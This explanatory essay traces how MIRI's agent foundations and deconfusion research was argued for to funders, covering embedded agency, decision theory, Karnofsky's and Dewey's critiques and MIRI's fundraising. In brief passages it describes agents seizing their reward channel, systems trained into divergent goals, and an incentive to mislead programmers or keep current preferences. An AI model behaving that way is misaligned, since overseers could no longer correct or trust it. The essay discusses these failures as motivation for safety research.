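# How agent foundations and deconfusion research have been justified to funders

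## What agent foundations research is and why funders cannot measure it

Agent foundations is theoretical research on how an idealised agent would reason, make decisions and pursue goals. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it to reach a goal, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. Researchers hope this work will help engineers design safe advanced AI systems. They draw on mathematical logic, probability theory, computer science and philosophy, and usually produce definitions or theorems.

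The field took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and has depended largely on philanthropic money. Its donors have had trouble knowing what they were paying for. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest institutional funder, recommended a $500,000 grant in 2016 even though it wrote that it had found the institute's work especially difficult to evaluate.

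### The four classic topics

MIRI calls the core of agent foundations highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which means complete, principled descriptions of how an AI system should reason and decide. The name comes from MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which divides HRAD into four topics. The agenda also discusses systems that tolerate their designers' mistakes and systems that learn what people value, but Soares and Fallenstein thought HRAD had the most problems that researchers could start on.

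One topic is how an agent can model a world that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through a screen, acts on it only through a controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it, and a full model would have to include Emmy and her own modelling.

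Theorists have a good account of Alexei. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler worlds count for more. AIXI discards the programs that its observations contradict and takes the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. No computer program can carry out this procedure in full, so AIXI never appears in the worlds it considers, and the account does not carry over to Emmy. Agents like her are part of the world they reason about, smaller than it, and able to reason about themselves. The study of such agents is called embedded agency. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) rigorously analyze the failures that people commonly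 attribute to AIXI as a model of these agents.

Decision theory, as MIRI uses the term, is the study of what makes an action the best one available. The obvious method, comparing what would happen under each action, can fail if Emmy understands herself well enough to predict which one she will take, because she then knows the others will not happen. Suppose she can pick up a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If she is certain she will not take the $10, the probability of her taking it is zero, and the standard formula for the expected value of taking it divides zero by zero.

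Demski and Garrabrant describe a worse failure, in a program that decides by searching for proofs. The program takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose there were a proof of the statement "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". The program would find the proof and take the $5, which would make the statement true. The first half would hold because the program did get $5, and the second half because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The program can prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement. The proof therefore exists, and given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.

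Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a box containing a complicated Rube Goldberg machine that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. Someone might have the machine's complete plans and still not know which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knows the plans also knows everything that follows from them. Real reasoners face such uncertainty nearly all the time, for instance when they try to predict what a piece of software will do.

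MIRI calls the remaining topic Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. It concerns an agent that builds a successor more capable than itself, or rewrites its own code to become more capable. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. Engineers could use existing program verification methods to check that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. But if an agent checking the general could work out in advance what it would do in every situation, the general would be no smarter than the checker. The checker has to rely on a broader ground for trust, such as "it reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound". That argument fails in formal logic, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on such a system therefore cannot vouch for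 a successor that uses the same one.

MIRI later changed the labels. Its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) merged logical uncertainty with the modelling problem under the name "embedded world-models". It put Vingean reflection, most of the work on error tolerance and most of the work on learning human values under "robust delegation". It also added "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping the parts of one agent from working against each other. Around the same time, MIRI began to call the aim of such work deconfusion, the ability to think about a topic without talking nonsense.

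### MIRI and the people who pay

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, it spent several years mainly writing about AI safety for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting the Singularity Summit conference. In 2013 it took its present name and made technical research its main focus, and the agenda followed a year later. It was a small organisation outside mainstream academia. In 2015 it spent $1.65 million and took in slightly less.

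MIRI has since changed its strategy, and much of the current work happens elsewhere. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey, lists Abram Demski, Alex Altair and Sam Eisenstat among those working on agent foundations. It also lists three full-time researchers for a related programme, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026.

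Four kinds of funder matter here:

- Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaking organisation with a professional staff. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.
- The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from many people and leaves the choice of grants to a small committee. It has paid individual researchers as well as organisations.
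- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. The *Shallow review* names it, along with Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies, as a funder of Kosoy's programme.
- Individual donors give directly, some of them to MIRI and some through websites where projects post requests for money. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, one such funder explains a $25,000 contribution to an organisation that supports basic research, while granting that some of this research has a low chance of paying off.

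These funders differ widely in how much checking they can do. Daniel Dewey, then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, which few private donors could match. Even then, Open Philanthropy wrote that it was not confident it fully understood the research.

### Why the usual measures fail

Funders of machine-learning research can look at benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which anyone can score a system. Agent foundations has no equivalent, partly because its researchers are still looking for a way to score agents. Soares and Fallenstein ask what metric would capture how well an agent would perform in the real world. Their best candidate was Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 proposal to score an agent by the reward it could collect across all computable environments. Soares and Fallenstein called this the type of formalisation they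 wanted, but thought it inadequate because the highest scores would probably go to agents that seize control of the channel that delivers their reward and neglect whatever the reward was supposed to encourage.

MIRI's researchers graded their own progress on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). They gave their work on embedded world-models a 5 for both 2015 and 2016 and a 2 for 2017, and their work on decision theory a 3 in all three years. They also published forecasts, which makes the exercise more informative than self-assessment alone. For 2017, they had predicted a 1 in robust delegation but gave themselves a 4. MIRI warned that its new categories made its 2016 forecasts look more accurate than they had been, because two errors in opposite directions now cancelled out. Donors could learn from the grades where the researchers thought they were making progress. But the grades depended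 on the researchers' own view of how important their best results were, and included work that nobody had yet written up, so outsiders had little to check them against.

Peer review is the normal substitute for a score. It works when a field has many competent people with no stake in the paper. MIRI's work did not always fall within an academic subfield, and Open Philanthropy reported that relatively few people clearly had the right background to assess it. In 2016, Open Philanthropy looked for outside reviewers and found only one for a paper on machine-checked proofs, which was probably the closest of the set to an established specialism. The people who know the research best tend to be those who have chosen to do it, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of its value. An outsider's indifference is also hard to interpret, because the result may be poor or the outsider may not see what it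 is for.

Waiting to see whether the research proves useful is also little help to a funder who has to decide this year. Soares and Fallenstein want to understand two things: exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve, and why a particular practical system should be expected to solve it. Theorists could begin on the first in 2014, but Soares and Fallenstein wrote that the second had to wait for practical systems smarter than humans, which nobody had built. They accepted that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant, but argued that making no preparations was the larger risk. Even if advanced AI arrives and no catastrophe follows, it may be unclear whether the theory had anything to do with that outcome.

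Good theory is also hard to evaluate because it can look obvious once people have it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He knew about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, but argued that a mere machine could not play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no move follows necessarily from a position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal solution, which is to lay out the tree of possible moves and replies and work backwards from the end. Programming students now learn this early on. Soares and Fallenstein use the story to argue that conceptual advances are hard to recognize once they have been made. That seems right, but it doesn't help a funder identify the advances, since trivial results look obvious too.

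### Quality, relevance and replaceability

Some of the confusion about whether this research deserves money comes from conflating three questions that need different evidence: whether the work is technically good (quality), whether it is relevant to the risks from advanced AI (relevance), and whether it would happen without this particular grant (replaceability).

Mathematicians and computer scientists can check whether a proof is correct, whether the result is new, and whether it was difficult to prove. These checks don't show whether the theorem is relevant to AI risk, so Open Philanthropy asked its advisers separately how relevant MIRI's agenda was and how much progress MIRI had made on it.

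Relevance depends on what future AI systems will be like and how their designers will work, and expertise in logic does not equip a referee to judge either. Relevant research can also do harm. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that some people see decision theory and logical uncertainty as general AI theory, and that progress on them might make it easier to build any intelligent system, safe or unsafe. They answered that the theory would help markedly more with safe systems. A funder who doubts this could consider the mathematics excellent and still decline to fund it.

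Replaceability is how far someone else would have funded or done the work anyway. Soares and Fallenstein chose their problems partly with this in mind. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active research community was already studying it, and they tried to avoid problems that could safely be left to later AI systems. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI was likely to attract less money from traditional sources than most other research it could support, and that a grant might therefore make a large difference if the work was better than it looked. But a lack of other funders does not make useless research valuable, and those funders may have stayed away because they had looked at the work and thought it weak.

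## The argument that safe engineering needs basic theory first

Donors who could not measure agent foundations research could still ask for an argument that it was relevant. MIRI developed one between 2012 and 2017, arguing that nobody could be confident in an advanced AI system without understanding how it ought to reason, and that researchers could work out much of the theory before anyone built such a system.

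### What Karnofsky found missing

Holden Karnofsky (2012), co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. The institute hoped to develop "Friendliness theory", a theory of how to give a vastly superhuman AI goals in reasonable harmony with human ones. Karnofsky doubted that this would make anyone safer. He imagined that the institute had built such an AI, had a formal argument that its goals were safe, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. The definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI's model of the world might have a flaw that would show only after launch. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct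 them along the way.

Karnofsky also thought the Singularity Institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps calculates a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it, while an agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. He expected that even very advanced AI could work as a tool, and that people could use it to run safe experiments, which might make any earlier Friendliness theory unnecessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that calling a system a tool leaves most of the difficulty in place, because getting the mathematics right is not much easier for a tool than for an agent. He did not completely deny that tools might be safer.

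Karnofsky's other main objection was that the theory would probably be irrelevant. He had already raised this with Jaan Tallinn in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn wanted more tools for safe AI development, but admitted that it was hard to assess their value so long before they would be needed. Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his issue, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

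Karnofsky also listed evidence that outsiders could have used but the institute had not supplied. The only goals he found it committing to be measured by were basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. Its well-known supporters had not endorsed its specific arguments on the record. He also had doubts about its management, because in 2009 thieves had taken $118,803 from the institute, which had a budget of $541,080. He said that better endorsements or more impressive achievements could change his mind, and suggested that the institute produce harmless innovations that anyone could recognise as impressive, preferably ones it could sell. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

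Many supporters argued that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for money and promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify paying. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied primarily on this argument, and that for some time he thought it was his main disagreement with them. The institute's most prominent figures also rejected the argument, so the institute had to show that its research had a reasonable chance of helping.

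### From the far future to a list of problems

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of the critique and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or had not received a clear written answer. The following year, in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), he addressed people interested in effective altruism, the attempt to do as much good as possible with one's resources.

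Muehlhauser started from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's claim that humanity's course over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years matters most. He thought that machines far more intelligent than people were probably inevitable, and that their effects might override every other trend. He compared the situation to launching a probe towards distant solar systems that will soon be out of reach. People on Earth can affect those systems only by changing what is on the probe.

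In a footnote, Muehlhauser gave a more formal version that Beckstead had suggested. In this version, humanity's future is, to a first approximation, all that matters, and it depends more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of any project that improves that development, and Friendly AI research is the most promising such project. Muehlhauser called this last claim the most dubious and least explored part of the argument. He named several rivals to Friendly AI research, including research on AI strategy, better technological forecasting and the improvement of science in general. A donor could agree with him about the far future and fund one of those instead.

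MIRI (2014) used the same opening about future people in a profile for a book on effective altruism, but readers also needed to know what the research involved. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he still had to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. The 2014 agenda described them. In June 2015, according to MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), Muehlhauser left MIRI to look for philanthropic opportunities at Open Philanthropy, which had begun as an offshoot of GiveWell. Nate Soares, who had written the agenda with Benya Fallenstein, then had to defend the claim that Muehlhauser had found dubious.

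### Why Soares thought testing was not enough

Soares made his case in *MIRI's Approach*, which MIRI (2015) published as part of a fundraiser. He began with a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of the program's solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, whereas a human designer would have relied on capacitors. If Bird and Layzell had tested their designs on a virtual board with only the features they thought relevant, they would have missed this possibility.

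Soares concluded that extensive testing is essential but insufficient for a system smarter than its designers, and that the designers also need to understand how it searches for solutions and why it should find only acceptable ones. He and Karnofsky both worried about a flaw that nobody notices until the system is running. Karnofsky distrusted theory without experiments, which is compatible with Soares's view that experiments need theory. The oscillator supports Soares on the limits of testing. It gives less support to theory, since a theorist who left radio waves out of the mathematics would have missed the problem too.

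To find the missing theory, Soares asked what researchers would still be unable to do if the problem were far simpler. In his example, they have a computer the size of Jupiter and want it to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined precisely as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Unlimited computing power would be enough for some tasks. For example, if an indestructible box displayed pictures and questions about them, then scored the answers, a limited version of AIXI could learn to answer very well by using computer programs as its guesses about how the box works.

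The method never has to examine the contents of its guesses, because the score provides all the information it needs. Diamond has no such score, so the system would have to examine its model of the world, find the carbon atoms in it and estimate how much diamond each plan would produce. It would also have to keep the same goal after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. In 2015 nobody knew how to write that program for a computer of any size. Soares contrasted such problems with those that researchers can solve in principle but not yet in practice, and said the latter occupied most of the AI field.

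He argued that solving a problem in principle gives engineers concepts they can use later, even if nobody runs the ideal solution. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, came 46 years after Shannon's description of perfect play and did not search the whole tree of moves. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before modern computers existed. Attempts to formalise uncertainty ran into paradoxes for centuries, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others put probability theory on firm foundations. Designers who know Bayesian inference, the use of probability to revise beliefs in the light of evidence, can check whether a system gives some possibility a starting probability of zero, which no evidence could then raise.

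These cases show that people can develop useful theory well before its application, but not how often the attempt succeeds, because Soares chose successes. Karnofsky had warned in 2012 about a similar bias, judging a new organisation's prospects by the successful organisations one has heard of. Soares also thought that neural network researchers could probably have got quite far without probability theory, though he expected they would have had a harder time designing highly reliable systems. Soares and Fallenstein had likewise acknowledged that practical applications often come before theory, but they claimed that certain theoretical insights must come first when mistakes could cost lives.

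### Dewey's five steps

By 2017 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI money and still had strong reservations about its research. Daniel Dewey and his colleagues tried to write detailed cases for HRAD, but did not find them persuasive or think that they captured MIRI's views well. Dewey fell back on a simpler case, which he worded with Karnofsky:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough.
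2. Designers who have no satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to leave the system with catastrophically wrong goals.
4. Designers without such a description are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe. They should first understand what they are doing, starting with that description.
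5. The case depends on the value of fundamental understanding in avoiding problems that nobody has foreseen. It does not depend on particular failures or on which HRAD topic would prevent them.

Dewey accepted step 1 for certain advanced systems. On step 2, he agreed that AIXI and other existing theories were unsatisfying, mostly or entirely for the reasons MIRI gave, but this falls short of agreeing that designers without a better theory will make many mistakes. He accepted a weaker version of step 3, that *some* plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He also agreed with part of step 4, that people should be very worried if they have no description of what an advanced system is doing that makes them confident in it. But he doubted that HRAD would supply this description, and thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. People might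 then trust a decision because they would endorse each step that led to it.

Soares thought steps 2 and 3 were a decent summary of MIRI's reasons, but he corrected the claim about minor mistakes. He worried about early choices that seem small but later make the whole system very hard to align with its operators' intentions. Any large piece of software has trivial flaws, and he did not expect an advanced AI system to need perfect or provably safe code. His example of a harmful early choice was the C programming language, whose designers in the early 1970s marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. A program that copies such text without checking can run past the end of the memory reserved for it, and this choice was still a major source of security holes decades later. The example shows how much harm a small early decision can do,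 but it is weaker evidence that theory is needed first, because recording the length was a known alternative and the designers may have misjudged the consequences.

Soares thought a serious design flaw would most likely produce a system that did not work or, failing that, one whose developers could easily see that it had the wrong goals. He did not expect it to lead straight to catastrophe. If a careful team asked him how its project would probably fail, he would say that it might be unable to build advanced AI at all, or might see that its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time. On this account, theory would mainly help a careful team that had got stuck. That is easier to believe than step 3, but other kinds of research might help the team just as well.

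Soares had identified this as a central disagreement the year before. In an online question session during another fundraiser (MIRI, 2016), someone asked why Open Philanthropy's advisers did not share MIRI's priorities. Soares replied that he and one of the advisers, Paul Christiano, disagreed about how hard it would be to align AI without a principled understanding of its abstract reasoning. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) added that he did not think they disagreed about how likely people were to have that understanding by default. But he suspected he was more optimistic about using basic research to change which kind of transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution) came first.

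In his last correction, to step 5, Soares put less emphasis on unforeseen problems, because MIRI often thought about kinds of failure that it considered easy to foresee. For example, a system's objective might match its designers' intentions while the system is weak but diverge from them as it grows more capable, or a system might have an incentive to mislead its programmers. MIRI chose to work on basic problems whose solutions it expected to help with many such failures at once. Soares gave the example of logical uncertainty. He argued that any system that reasons realistically about the world will face it, and that designers who understand that reasoning should find it easier to direct the system at the right goals.

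Dewey found this confusing because the example seemed to show MIRI choosing a problem without reference to any concrete failure. MIRI replied that its picture of likely failures shaped its priorities as a whole, and that individual open problems usually didn't correspond simply to individual failures. That is a reasonable way to do basic research, but it makes MIRI's case harder to check, because a funder cannot point to a solved problem and name the danger that solving it removed.

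### Whether the missing theory is MIRI's theory

Even if designers need a theory they lack, it may not be the one MIRI was working on. Dewey did not think MIRI would rule out other kinds of basic science for AI, only that it knew of none that looked similarly valuable. He doubted HRAD's method, which he called a "complete axiomatic approach". In this approach, researchers look for a set of axioms that completely describes some aspect of reasoning, and they choose the axioms because they, or the properties that follow from them, are desirable.

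Dewey found no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. He thought AIXI was a particularly strong example of this, because it was very close to HRAD and researchers had had years to apply it. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this supported a much weaker case than MIRI's. He acknowledged that perhaps too few people had tried.

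He also gave two reasons why trying might not help. Engineers would have to approximate the ideal theory, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Or the theory might describe a system correctly without being useful. For example, someone might in principle describe a neural network that learns to predict its next input as an approximation to AIXI's method of prediction, but this might not help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail.

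Soares thought the objection was reasonable in general, but did not think AIXI was the best test. He thought AIXI had had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as a preference for simple explanations and a search through possible moves, so people who knew those ideas learned little from the combination. He pointed back to Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and said that a good theory of logical uncertainty could be useful in the way that Bayesian justifications already were in machine learning. He was unsure whether he and Dewey disagreed about the value of such justifications or meant different things by basic insights.

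The answer explains why AIXI might be a poor guide, but it changes the standard of success. Engineers can use pieces of Bayesian inference without a complete description of an ideal agent. One reader of Dewey's critique suggested that HRAD could be useful in a similar way, and compared it to temporal logic. Programmers use this formal language to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it", and can then check whether their software meets them. The logic covers only one part of a design. If HRAD produced tools like that, Dewey's objection to complete descriptions would be much weaker. But programmers can try temporal logic on software they already have, and Dewey was asking for a comparable use of HRAD.

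He said that trying to apply complete descriptions to existing AI systems would be very informative and was the most likely way for him to become more confident in HRAD. In his 2016 comments, Soares wrote that MIRI's researchers mostly chose problems by trying to design a safe system in theory and looking for obstacles they could not overcome even in principle, rather than by working backwards from imagined disasters. He said they relied on mathematical intuitions to decide which obstacle to pursue, and that he had found these very hard to convey to Open Philanthropy. He hoped that outsiders would find it easier to judge those intuitions over time, once MIRI had a track record of solving its problems or failing to.

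## Deconfusion: the argument from clearing up confused concepts

Daniel Dewey had looked for a case of someone using a theory like MIRI's on a real AI system and found none. In November 2018, MIRI gave its supporters a reason not to expect one yet. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Soares (2018) argued that the research was meant to clear up confused ideas about AI, which he called deconfusion, so that whoever eventually builds an advanced system can see the problem clearly. The post appeared under his name, but several MIRI staff members wrote parts of it.

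MIRI wanted support for new work as well as for agent foundations. Its researchers had begun to write software to test their intuitions and to look for an alternative to the usual way of training AI systems. They did not intend to publish the details anytime soon, but Soares said the new work had the same aim as agent foundations. He wrote that anyone who wasn't excited about MIRI's earlier theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either.

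### What Soares meant by deconfusion

Soares defined deconfusion as, roughly, making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His main example is infinity. At ten, he had only confused thoughts about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which in ordinary arithmetic would give 8 = 0. He thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused.

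In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor replaced the vague question of how big infinity is with the precise question of whether two collections have the same size. They do if their members can be paired one to one with none left over. Adding eight items to the top of an endless list does not change its size, because every old item can move down eight places. But subtracting infinity from infinity has no single answer. Taking the even numbers away from 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves infinitely many numbers, while taking away every number above 8 leaves eight. It is therefore invalid to cancel infinity from both sides of 8 + ∞ = ∞, and the contradiction 8 = 0 does not follow.

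Soares concluded that deconfusion can pass from one person to another because, by the age of 20, he could think clearly about infinity despite being a worse mathematician than Cantor or the best mathematicians of 1700. He saw the same thing in physics. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects by following an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, found the mathematical language for it and, as Soares tells it, reduced those pages to three lines. Soares also cited Archimedes, who could solve some calculus problems roughly two thousand years before anyone could teach calculus as a formal method. In both cases, he argued, the field grew quickly only once researchers could pass the ideas on accurately.

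He thought the discussion of AI risk had changed in a similar way. In 1998, by his account, even people who later became serious thinkers on the subject said confused things such as "we could just unplug it." By 2018, a 14-year-old could avoid that confusion by reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Soares expected that researchers could not clear up some of the remaining confusions until their understanding of others had matured. If he was right, a donor who waited could not make up for the lost years by giving more later. But this fits less well with his claim that the new research could make good use of many more engineers and mathematicians than the old, because extra staff may speed up work on each confusion but cannot resolve it before the work it depends on is done.

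### Why "optimization" and "aiming" seemed too vague

Clear ideas are useful in any subject, so Soares also needed a reason why AI would be dangerous without them. He expected AI smarter than people to apply enormous "optimization", roughly the power to steer towards some outcome, to real problems. The greater that power, the more precisely its designers would have to aim it. Soares suspected that nobody, including researchers who cared a lot about safety, had precise enough ideas of "optimization" and "aiming". Part of his evidence was that he would have to be careful to avoid talking nonsense himself if someone pressed him to explain the two words.

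Engineers might build such a system anyway. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, which required no understanding of intelligence. It selected for genes that spread, but people do not simply pursue that goal; they also play video games and use birth control. AI engineers mostly rely on gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a system, each of which improves its score. Soares feared that they would use it to create a capable system whose goals differed from the ones they had trained it to pursue.

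Soares illustrated the confusion with the board-game programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Intuitively, they would not take over the world even on an implausibly large computer, partly because they reason only about a board. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but he could not say exactly what that means. It cannot require a correct theory of physics, because ancient people reasoned well without one. Perhaps it requires a small model of the whole of reality, but that leaves unexplained why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares thought that even these questions were probably confused, and that the alignment problem would be much easier once people could state it precisely.

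When Bensinger (2018) shared the update on the forum LessWrong, in *On MIRI's new research directions*, one commenter thought MIRI was making its own confusion worse. In machine learning, "optimization" nearly always means finding the highest or lowest value of a function. MIRI also used the word for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, and the commenter doubted that the two meanings had much in common. The comparison with evolution depends on both, because gradient descent searches for a system that scores well, and the worry is that it will find one that steers the world towards something else. The comment therefore supports Soares's claim that the concept was unclear, but suggests that MIRI's vocabulary caused some of the confusion.

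### The rocket analogy

MIRI also published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world that has aircraft and ideas for rockets but has not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. One speaker, Beth, works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute (also MIRI). She fears that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not reach it, and that nobody knows where to point it instead. The other speaker, Alfonso, thinks the pilot can keep the Moon in view and steer.

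Beth is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, assuming the Earth is a perfect sphere with no atmosphere. She calls this the "tiling positions" problem, after MIRI's "tiling agents" problem about agents that build successors like themselves. Alfonso objects that nobody will reach the Moon with a cannon. Beth knows that, but she thinks anyone who could plan a real Moon landing would find her problem easy, so it alarms her that nobody can solve it.

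Newton's laws make the calculation easy. The ball has to travel horizontally at a speed where it falls as fast as the ground curves away. That speed is √(gR), or about 7.9 kilometres per second, where g is the acceleration of a falling object and R is the Earth's radius. Someone who worked this out would understand what an orbit is, though they still wouldn't know how to build a rocket. Yudkowsky was suggesting that work on MIRI's odd-looking problems might lead to a similar understanding of AI. The essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* had used the same cannonball example to explain why theorists' questions can look out of touch to engineers.

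Beth also makes the stronger claim that a plan for reaching the Moon has roughly no chance if it merely sounds as if it might work. She might give it an 85 percent chance if people understand it so well that it seems certain to work in good conditions. On this view, no plan has a real chance without theory.

The dialogue explains MIRI's view well, but it is weak evidence that the view is correct. Readers already know that Newton's laws exist and that Beth is looking in the right place. Beth herself isn't sure, and after suggesting that her cannonball may reveal something fundamental, she adds "Or maybe not!" *An extended rocket alignment analogy* also points out that in the real history of spaceflight, Newtonian mechanics was useful but not sufficient, and that many of the other problems were at least as difficult.

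### What donors were now paying for

The deconfusion argument changed what MIRI promised. In 2015 Soares had defended theory as a source of concepts that engineers could use later, but in 2018 he presented the understanding itself as the immediate result. Machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory, he wrote, and "they're not supposed to". He also said that the new algorithms MIRI was investigating would not be sorting pictures of cats anytime soon. Logical induction excited him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and now somebody could.

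If that is the product, Dewey's failure to find an application no longer counts against the work. But practical use remained the eventual goal. Soares thought most of MIRI's expected impact came from the possibility that its research would lead to a principled understanding that MIRI could explain to AI researchers, much as people can now teach calculus. In the meantime, donors could not judge progress by practical use.

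Soares wrote that, for the moment, people had to discern deconfusion "mostly via abstract arguments", with only weak support from demonstrations of what the understanding made possible. He said that many at MIRI nonetheless saw strong practical relevance in the work, because they had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress. He did not say which feats those were, so donors could not watch for them.

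He also quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and the president of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning. Without the concept of deconfusion, she wrote, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane", the work of a group that got excited about results with a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering, and that mostly left politics and outreach to others. With the concept, MIRI seemed to her to be working directly on what looked like the critical problem. Salamon was not a neutral judge, but her account implies that a donor who rejected the concept would have little reason to give.

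MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) presented the update alongside the launch of a fundraiser. MIRI (2018) expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, up from roughly $3.5 million in 2018 and $2.1 million in 2017. It had already raised about $4.3 million that year and set targets of $500,000 and $1.2 million for the rest of the year. In the appeal, MIRI repeated that it wanted anyone who could speed up its "become less confused about AI alignment" work. MIRI (2018) received $946,981 from 345 donors. It is unclear how many of them the argument persuaded, since the campaign also offered matching funds and MIRI already had many supporters.

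### The successes that MIRI claimed

Soares argued that MIRI could succeed partly because it had, "according to me, at least", some history of success at this kind of research. He listed conceptual advances to which MIRI had contributed. Outsiders could check something about each advance, but rarely what mattered most to a donor.

| Claimed advance | What an outsider could check | What would remain uncertain |
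|---|---|---|
| The understanding that AI accidents are an important risk | Who made the arguments, and when | How much of the later concern was due to MIRI |
| The understanding that a safe advanced AI is possible in theory, and worth researching early | Whether the arguments are sound, such as the one that an agent will by default want to keep its current preferences | Whether they apply to systems that engineers can actually build |
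| Early statements of problems such as corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction) and subsystem alignment | Publication dates, and whether other researchers took the problems up | Whether these are the problems that will matter |
| Timeless decision theory and its successors | What each theory recommends in a given puzzle, and how well an agent that follows it does | Whether the puzzles are a fair test |
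| Logical induction | The definition and the proofs | Whether anyone designing a safe system will need it |
| Reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device | The proof that such a device is free of contradiction | Whether it helps anyone understand agents with limited computing power |
| Smaller results, including cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma | The proofs | Their relevance to AI risk |

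The result on cooperation is the example of deconfusion that is easiest to check. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. The usual conclusion is that rational players who meet only once will betray each other. Now suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both programs would find it and cooperate. The programs' logic can prove this conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate, and they do. A program that always betrays can't exploit either of them, because there is no valid proof that it will cooperate.

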